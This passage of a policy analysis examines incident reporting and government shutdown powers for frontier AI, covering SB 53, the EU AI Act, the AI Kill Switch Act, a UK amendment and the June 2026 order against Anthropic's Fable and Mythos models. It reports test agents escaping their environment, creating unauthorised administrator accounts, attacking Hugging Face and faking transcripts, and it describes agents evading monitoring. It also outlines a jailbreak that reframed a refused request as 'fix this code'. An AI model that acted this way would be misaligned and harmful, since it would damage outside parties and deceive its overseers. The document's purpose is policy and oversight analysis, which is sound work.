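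The code's five-day rule is the most useful of these for a suspected rogue AI. It covers cyberattacks and the removal of model weights, and a developer has to report when it suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, without waiting for proof. The EU's AI Office, which receives the reports, may not learn of a near miss until a four-weekly update on another incident, or until a final report up to 60 days after that incident ends. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model only after it learns of the danger.

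SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, although a California Assembly analysis describes it as running from the incident itself. The difference is large when a developer does not know what its agents are doing. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the agents had left. Even a one-hour deadline counted from then would have been too late to help stop the intrusion.

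With an earlier trigger, the length of the deadline would have determined whether a report was due before the break-in. If the law had required a report on agents that gain access nobody gave them, and the deadline had run from OpenAI's findings on 27 June, a five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July, nine days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside.

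The report would then have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53's reporting provisions do not require it to warn a possible victim or a carrier. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The office must also publish anonymised totals each year, which may help legislators but will not help anyone respond to an attack. The first totals are due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

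*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but says that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in California's definitions could easily spread.

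### How governments report outbreaks of disease

Public health officials have long had to report dangers before they understand them. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2005, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may threaten other countries.

Governments must always give notification of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype. They must also do so for any other event that officials judge to meet at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government has 24 hours from completing its assessment to give notification, even if it doesn't know the cause or whether someone released the disease deliberately.

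Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate triggers partly on the list of four diseases. A laboratory can test for smallpox, but nobody has an equivalent test for loss of control, so an AI list would work better if it named events that leave a record, such as an agent creating an administrator account without permission.

If WHO learns of a possible outbreak from the press or another unofficial source, it can ask the government concerned to verify the report, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government won't cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Even so, when WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, it received no information until 3 January, and it could not send its own inspectors without China's consent.

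Neither SB 53's reporting provisions nor the parts of the AI Act described above give a victim a comparable way to get an answer. Members of the public can report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review their reports. With a verification power, an authority could have written to every major developer on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI had attacked it, and asked each one to search its records within 24 hours. A thorough search at OpenAI might have found the connection on 17 July, three days before the companies did and two days before the agents took over one of the machines that ran their test environment. A hurried search might have missed the connection and led OpenAI to deny it in good faith.

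### Which warning signs appear early enough

A rule that requires reporting before harm occurs needs a list of behaviours to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators, which are expected signs, and distinguishes them from indications, which are documented cases. For example, "An agent acquires access it was not given" is an indicator that anyone could have written years ago, while the two administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created on 26 June were an indication.

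Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful indicator for an early report. To gain more access, an agent usually has to create accounts, use credentials or open connections, and these actions leave records as they happen. A developer that finds such records on its own test machines already knows that an AI is responsible.

Self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, can be obvious when someone tries to stop a system, but by then they already suspect it. Deception and scheming (covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate) are more serious signs but much less dependable, because a capable system hides them. The faked transcripts at OpenAI, for example, became public only at the end of August.

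Manipulation of users may be spread across thousands of private conversations, where no single victim sees enough to recognise it. Model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour, shows up only when someone compares a system's behaviour over weeks or months. Evidence of drift could justify an investigation but would rarely settle whether to cut a system off immediately. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend, because that goal happened to succeed in training. It is more an explanation for bad behaviour than a sign of it, and investigators usually reach it after the event.

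The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. Evidence that AI systems in general behave this way is therefore of little use in judging a particular alert. The institute's fourth warning level is closer to a test for a single case, because one of its criteria is that three or more indicators appear together. OpenAI's agents arguably met that criterion, with unauthorised access, deception and the pursuit of an unintended goal, but two of the three became clear only from reading the agents' transcripts. Requiring all three before reporting would have given up the chance to report earlier, on the first indicator alone.

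Reporting on one indicator alone has the opposite problem of producing too many reports. If agents seriously evade monitoring in about 2% of coding sessions, as Zhang found, a duty to report every case would produce 20,000 reports from a million sessions, and the office receiving them would soon stop reading them. The duty could instead cover agents that gain administrator rights without permission or reach a network their operator had closed to them, both of which OpenAI's agents had done by 27 June.

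## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that people, such as foreign intelligence officers, could misuse the models to attack software, not that the models had gone rogue. The case matters for rogue AI because a government got a widely used system shut down within hours, on technical evidence that its developer disputed. It was easier than a rogue AI case would be in one respect, since everyone knew which system was in question and its developer could switch it off.

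### From the launch to the lifting of the order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only approved security teams could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

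On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

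The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone, and users lost Fable at about 10 p.m. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. If Axios' source is right, Anthropic was given that deadline in the phone call, and it had expired almost three hours before the letter arrived.

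Anthropic's technical staff met department officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying he did so because talks had "yielded significant progress", and reports that he had judged the safeguards appropriate. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

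In a short public explanation, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) adds that Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable's hacking abilities harder to abuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

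### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of his 13 June post. His account is partly second-hand, since he bases it on conversations with people inside and outside government. Anthropic's version comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, and from the source who spoke to Axios.

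| Point in dispute | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester found | A way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos | A narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses in software |
| How serious it was | It could make a cyberweapon usable | Other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses |
| What the government asked for | A fix or the model's withdrawal | Both models' withdrawal within 90 minutes |
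| How Anthropic answered | It refused, and put its consumer product before safety | It explained why the finding was not serious |
| Why the order followed | It was a reluctant last resort | It was probably a misunderstanding |

The accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and that it did not comply until the letter came. It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to fix the flaw. The company later built a fix in less than three weeks, so it could have offered to build one on the first day. But it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, and its source says officials had not explained the threat.

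The White House may have had another reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, it would be a much better reason for an export control than anything in Sacks's account, but nobody has published evidence for it.

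### What outsiders could check

The government did not publish the letter, but reporters obtained copies. Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick had cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain what had convinced him that the risk was real. Amazon declined to discuss any conversations with the government.

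Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

1. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known weaknesses and wrote some new code with weaknesses planted in it.
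2. They asked Fable to review the code for security issues, and it refused.
3. They asked it to "fix this code" instead, and it did.
4. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. But *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said they were mainly about Fable writing "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate how to exploit a weakness. The two descriptions may well refer to the same scripts. Defenders usually test a repair by attacking the weakness to see whether the attack still works, and an attacker could develop the same test into a tool.

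Anthropic's first statement described the jailbreak only as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company did not add until 30 June that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. It also reported that every other model it had tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. That is good evidence that this output gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about how much more a skilled attacker could have got out of Fable with the same jailbreak. Finding that out would have required trying it on harder targets. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders could not repeat its tests without Amazon's report.

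More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who signed it, notes that her colleagues had not read the report. Their signatures are evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but almost no evidence of whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

The government's own analysis is even harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. S&P Global's report of the hearing includes no date or findings for any CAISI evaluation of the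 jailbreak.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and a strong safeguard can still have a flaw. But if CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, its analysis seems less likely to have persuaded Lutnick to act.

### The "is informed" letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department has sent such letters to chip makers, including Nvidia, about sales to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), these letters usually concern particular customers, and no earlier one was as broad as the letter to Anthropic.

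Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security demand a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence users in a listed country. The regulation does not specify how sure officials must be that the risk exists, and it does not require them to publish findings or hear from the company first. A company that receives a letter demanding a licence can apply for one, but the bureau starts from a presumption of refusal.

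The Administrative Procedure Act might normally fill these gaps, because it makes federal agencies consult the public before they issue most rules, sets procedures for formal hearings and lets people challenge decisions in court. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from those parts of the act, according to the text on GovInfo. As written, the export-control rules set a lower standard than reasonable suspicion, which has to rest on specific facts. Officials may have had such facts about Fable, but the law did not make them share any with Anthropic.

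Lutnick's other legal basis was a 2018 statute that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies by informing a company. The statute's text on FindLaw applies this power to technologies the government has already identified through a process with a notice and comment period. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked whether the department had followed the required process. Their letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) also requested the "evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision, the technical evaluations and the names of whoever prepared them. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said nobody had needed to ask them.

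Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train a copy of a model on its answers, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. With great effort, people can also work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

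No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He reasons that export law most easily covers a model's weights, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point the two sides disputed. He calls the order a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a process, which bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act are meant to do.

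### A defence of the order

The best argument for the order starts with Anthropic's own statements. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown criticizes the order's worldwide scope but accepts that these reported abilities give the finding of unacceptable risk a factual basis in the public record. Fable is the same model with a filter added. Uren (2026) points out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that a universal jailbreak would have given every Fable user the abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had conceded at the launch that it probably could not rule one out.

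When a trusted company reports a hole in a model's filter and the developer declines to pause the model, a government could reasonably act first and investigate afterwards. The developer can switch the model back on after the investigation, whereas any attack tool the model writes in the meantime can't be taken back.

The threshold formula supports part of this argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing the models for 18 days costs $500 million and averts $50 billion of harm if the safeguards have failed broadly. The threshold is then 0.5 / 50.5, or about a 1% probability of broad failure, so the government would not have needed anything close to proof.

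The order needed evidence of a broad failure, and a narrow jailbreak is weak evidence of one. Testers would very probably find a narrow jailbreak within days whether or not a universal one existed. If the chance of finding one is 95% with a broad failure and 80% without, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. An official who had put the probability of a broad failure at 0.5% before Amazon's call should have raised it only to 0.6%. An official who already put it above 1% had grounds to stop the launch on 9 June, before hundreds of millions of people had access.

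Sources also disagree about whether anyone tried to stop Fable's release. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Uren cites an official who said that the administration had asked for a delay and that Anthropic had declined.

The defence therefore depends on evidence that the public has not seen. Proof that a Chinese group had been using Mythos, for example, would have a far higher likelihood ratio than Amazon's experiment. The other five companies might also have supplied something new, but if they only passed on what Amazon had found, their calls added no further evidence.

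### Confirmation, speed and scope

The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call. The report has never been publicly confirmed. CAISI had the skill to confirm it, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. Anthropic had an interest in the answer, and so did Amazon, as both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. An outside evaluator could have helped, but the published accounts don't mention one examining the report for the government before the letter was sent.

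By the night of the order, Anthropic had already concluded that other models could find the same weaknesses. A neutral tester with Amazon's report could probably have checked this and tried the jailbreak on harder targets in a day or two. Waiting that long would have been dangerous only if someone hostile had also found the jailbreak or was likely to within days. The model had been public for three days when the order came.

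The order was much wider than the suspicion behind it. The jailbreak involved Fable's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos, which only approved organisations could use. The legal ground was about military intelligence in a few countries, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies who were using Mythos to defend their own systems. It also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have been needed to fix the flaw. In practice, Americans lost access to both models too.

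In another respect the order was too narrow. Export law gave Lutnick power only over foreigners' access, which was poorly suited to a product flaw that an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied with the order and left the flaw open to every American user. However, the total shutdown that followed was what officials had asked for by phone at 1 p.m.

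Milder measures might have been enough. Anthropic already sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, and could perhaps have sent it every request to repair code while someone checked the report. Programmers would have lost a useful tool for a few days, but everyone else could have kept using Fable. Only the harm that this would not have prevented counts in favour of a full shutdown, so the true threshold for the order was higher than 1%.

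The order was also not fully provisional, because nothing would have made it lapse if confirmation failed. It applied "until further notice", as quoted by NewsTimes (2026), and the House members had to ask what criteria the department would use to lift it. It ended through negotiation, after Anthropic had changed its product and made promises. Nobody can say with confidence whether the order was a false positive, because this outcome fits both accounts. Sacks can point to a flaw that Anthropic fixed under pressure, and Anthropic can say it gave up some usefulness to end a misunderstanding.

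Without a published standard, people judged the order by what they assumed about the government's motives. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrating the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied any connection. The administration's discussions with OpenAI, which led that company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, support his denial. But OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. If true, that would justify the difference, but the department published no comparison.

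Some of the damage outlasted the 18 days. In a 3 August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five senators warned that customers who cannot predict a shutdown may switch to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. They asked the administration to explain its standards for emergency action, what opportunity affected companies have to provide technical evidence, and whether independent experts can help benchmark models. Kessler had told the House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

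## The evidence that shutdown laws and bills require

Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for its evidentiary standards for using a power that Congress had never designed for AI. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order as enormous power without a coherent legal framework. US and UK lawmakers have proposed shutdown powers written for AI, and the European Union already has one. A few words in each text determine how much a government must know before it acts.

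### The American bill: "has occurred" and "credible risk"

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, issue emergency orders to AI companies. An order could require a company to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The secretary must first determine "that a covered incident has occurred".

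The bill sets no standard of proof for that determination. If a company went to court, American administrative law would supply a rough one, because these orders, unlike most export-control decisions, would not be exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges would probably ask whether the secretary had looked at the relevant evidence and drawn a reasonable conclusion from it, not whether they would have reached it themselves. That gives the secretary some freedom, but officials still could not say that an incident had occurred if they only suspected or expected one.

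The bill requires less evidence for a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". One well-sourced warning could meet that test. The framework's measures include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, moving customers to an earlier version, and suspending it or shutting it down. But this part of the bill concerns what companies must be able to do, and the secretary only has to consider including the framework in the rules. It does not let the secretary order any of these measures on the basis of a credible risk.

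Suppose two independent signals lead a developer to put the probability of a rogue AI at 49%, as they did for the invented cloud company. That is surely a credible risk, and the threshold formula could justify drastic measures. But a secretary who sees the same evidence would think it slightly more likely that nothing has happened, and can hardly determine that an incident has occurred. If the developer declines to act, the secretary can issue subpoenas and investigate, but cannot order the developer to do anything in the meantime.

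A court might well conclude that Lieu and Moran left this gap on purpose, because another part of the bill lets the secretary ask the attorney general to sue over a violation that "is about to occur", and the emergency power has no such wording. The bill's supporters seem to disagree about what it does. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, quotes two advocates. Brendan Steinhauser describes a power to order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs", while Brad Carson describes a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Only Steinhauser's description fits the emergency power in the text.

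An argument for the stricter wording is that requiring a past event would make it harder for the government to take models offline on a prediction about misuse, as it had just done with two models in June. But the same condition applies to suspending one account as to shutting down a model with millions of users. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", but this ties the measure to how bad the incident is, not to how sure the secretary is. One fix would be to let the secretary order the mildest measures for a few days on a credible risk, and to keep the "has occurred" condition for full shutdowns.

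### What counts as a covered incident

Waiting for an incident is less restrictive than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of covered incident do not require anyone to have suffered harm:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
2. conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
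3. a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, subverts monitoring or gains access to its own weights.

Concealment and unintended goals are very broad categories. If even a few of the coding sessions in which Zhang found agents seriously evading monitoring count as concealment, every widely used coding agent has probably already had a covered incident. A secretary who wanted to shut down a popular model could easily find an incident to cite, and only the proportionality requirement could prevent the shutdown. But after a single alarming event that nobody could yet explain, the secretary might be unable to make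 any determination. The bill could therefore make it easier to act against a widely used model than against one that is behaving dangerously.

The definition of loss of control is also unclear about whose intentions matter. When a criminal operating an agent tells it to attack a bank, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not. If the developer's lack of intent is enough, the secretary does not have to establish that no human controls the agent, but every serious misuse of a model then counts as a loss of control. If both the developer and the operator must lack the intent, the secretary needs the instructions the agent received, which the developer normally has.

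### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

None of this applies to events that happen within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. Without the exclusion, a company that tested its models thoroughly would produce covered incidents every day. But the exclusion could also cover real break-ins, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test.

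OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the exclusion covers the attack. ExploitGym is a structured test in any ordinary sense, and the agents were still trying to pass it when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment", but it does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still cover a test after its environment has failed to contain the agents.

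The better argument is that the exclusion does not cover the attack. Nobody designed the test to include Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, and the agents' instructions treated any route other than the specified weakness as a failure. Once the agents were running commands on another company's servers, their conduct was outside the test, even though the test was still running. The exclusion exists so that developers can discover bad behaviour safely, and that purpose does not extend to an attack on a company outside the test. The attack would then count as a loss of control, because the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not given them. It might also count as concealment, since some agents faked parts of their transcripts.

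A second difficulty is that most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never released. The bill covers companies that make a powerful model available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI would presumably qualify through its commercial products, but it is debatable whether the secretary could give it orders about a model it does not sell. Lieu's office names only GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that escaped, and describes the bill as a response to cases where "a deployed AI model goes rogue". The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters could not have had the case in mind. They could still settle the matter by ending the exclusion whenever a test affects systems whose owners have not consented to the test.

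Even on the broadest reading, the bill would not have helped on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI had attacked it. The secretary could have determined that something serious had happened, but an order goes to "the covered entity at issue", and nobody knew which company that was.

### Who can receive an order, and how to challenge one

The bill does not cover carriers. It covers a company only if the company operates a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop (or a system that incorporates one), offers it to others and earns the $500 million from it. A cloud company qualifies if it sells enough access to such a model, but not merely by renting machines to someone else's agent, so the secretary could not order the invented cloud company to isolate its customer. If a stolen copy of a model were running on rented machines, the only covered company involved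 might be the developer, which cannot switch the copy off. The secretary could widen the definition by rule, but a definition that included carriers would have to differ greatly from the bill's description of an AI provider.

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the petition does not pause the order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal, so this process takes at most a week from the order. The company also has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not expressly require the company to petition the secretary first, but it sets no deadline for the court to rule.

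The maximum penalty for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company whose model earns just enough for the company to be covered.

A week is much shorter than the 18 days the June order lasted, but under the bill, the official who reconsiders an order is the one who issued it. The bill requires an audit after each order to verify that the company has complied, but it does not require anyone else to confirm that an incident occurred. An order also does not expire if the evidence turns out to be wrong. The most useful provision for confirming an incident later is the company's duty to preserve the model's weights and records, which would let an investigator run the experiment that the METR and Redwood team could not.

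### Suspicion and concern in the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 90 to 93 set out a series of steps concerning systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. None of these steps requires an incident to have happened.

| Article | Step | Wording that sets the threshold |
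|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission's AI Office | "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and information | "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The information already gathered is "insufficient", or the aim is to "investigate systemic risks" |
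| 93(1)(b) | The Commission requests measures to reduce the risk | The evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" |
| 93(1)(c) | The Commission requests that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "necessary and appropriate" |

The scientists' threshold is close to the American standard of reasonable suspicion. Their alert must describe the facts and give reasons, but it does not oblige the Commission to act. If the Commission decides to evaluate the model, it can demand access, including to the source code, and appoint independent experts. It can also fine a company that refuses access. These powers provide a legal route to the outside confirmation that was missing in the June case.

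For most of the series, the required evidence rises with the severity of the step, as it should under the threshold formula. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern", based on an evaluation, before it requests a safety fix. But the clause on the most severe step, withdrawing a model, mentions neither a concern nor an evaluation, and only the general condition "where necessary and appropriate" applies. A company could argue that withdrawal is "necessary" only if the Commission has strong evidence and has found milder measures inadequate, and the EU courts' general principle of proportionality would support that argument. The Commission could reply that the legislators left the requirement out so that the Commission could move quickly. The wording fits the Commission's reading better, but it would be strange if withdrawing a model needed less evidence than repairing it.

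These powers are poorly suited to an emergency that lasts hours. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, which normally include at least ten working days to be heard. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This exception is the closest these articles come to a provisional measure. A company also has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, though suing does not automatically suspend the decision.

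All these powers apply to the provider of a model. The Commission cannot use them to order a carrier to block traffic or a data centre to disconnect a customer, and it cannot switch off a model itself. If a provider ignores a request to withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

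The Commission has not yet used the strongest of these powers against OpenAI or Anthropic. By mid-October it had asked them how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

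That is four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, although the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers for the first 12 days. This pace is reasonable for deciding whether a company broke the rules, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is inside someone's servers for 58 hours.

The Next Web also reports that some lawyers think the tests are exempt from the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model quite well but fits GPT-5.6 Sol badly, because OpenAI was already selling Sol. The Commission could also cite the Act's preamble, which states that models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant obligations, even in some cases of purely internal use. A preamble can guide judges but cannot override an article. As with the American bill, the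 outcome may depend on whether an attack on a real company still counts as testing.

### The British proposal to shut down data centres

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors, including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The amendment would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" over data centres and over AI systems used by many people or essential services in Britain.

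Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text, which sets a two-layer threshold. The secretary of state must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI has caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

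Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister is 60% sure that an AI caused a compromise and that such a compromise has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 12%. Under the threshold formula, a shutdown that would prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile if the harm averted is more than about seven times the harm a mistaken shutdown would cause. Closing one data centre to save a national power grid would easily meet that condition.

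"Reasonable grounds to believe" suits an emergency better than "has occurred". English law treats belief as requiring more than suspicion, but a reasonable belief can turn out to be false. A court can ask what the minister knew at the time without first finding out what the AI was doing. The clause also applies whether the AI acted "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so the minister does not have to show that the AI acted without human control.

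The court challenge is weaker than its sponsor believed. Sobel told the House of Commons that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The text grants that right only against the powers to close premises and turn systems off when an operator is suspected of breaking the rules on preparing for a shutdown. In those cases, the High Court could cancel the requirements or order compensation. An operator that obeyed an ordinary shutdown direction would have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging government decisions.

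The proposal, unlike the American bill and Articles 90 to 93, sets separate conditions for restarting. Before a data centre could resume operations, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. Such a rule would have addressed OpenAI's premature restart of its tests in July.

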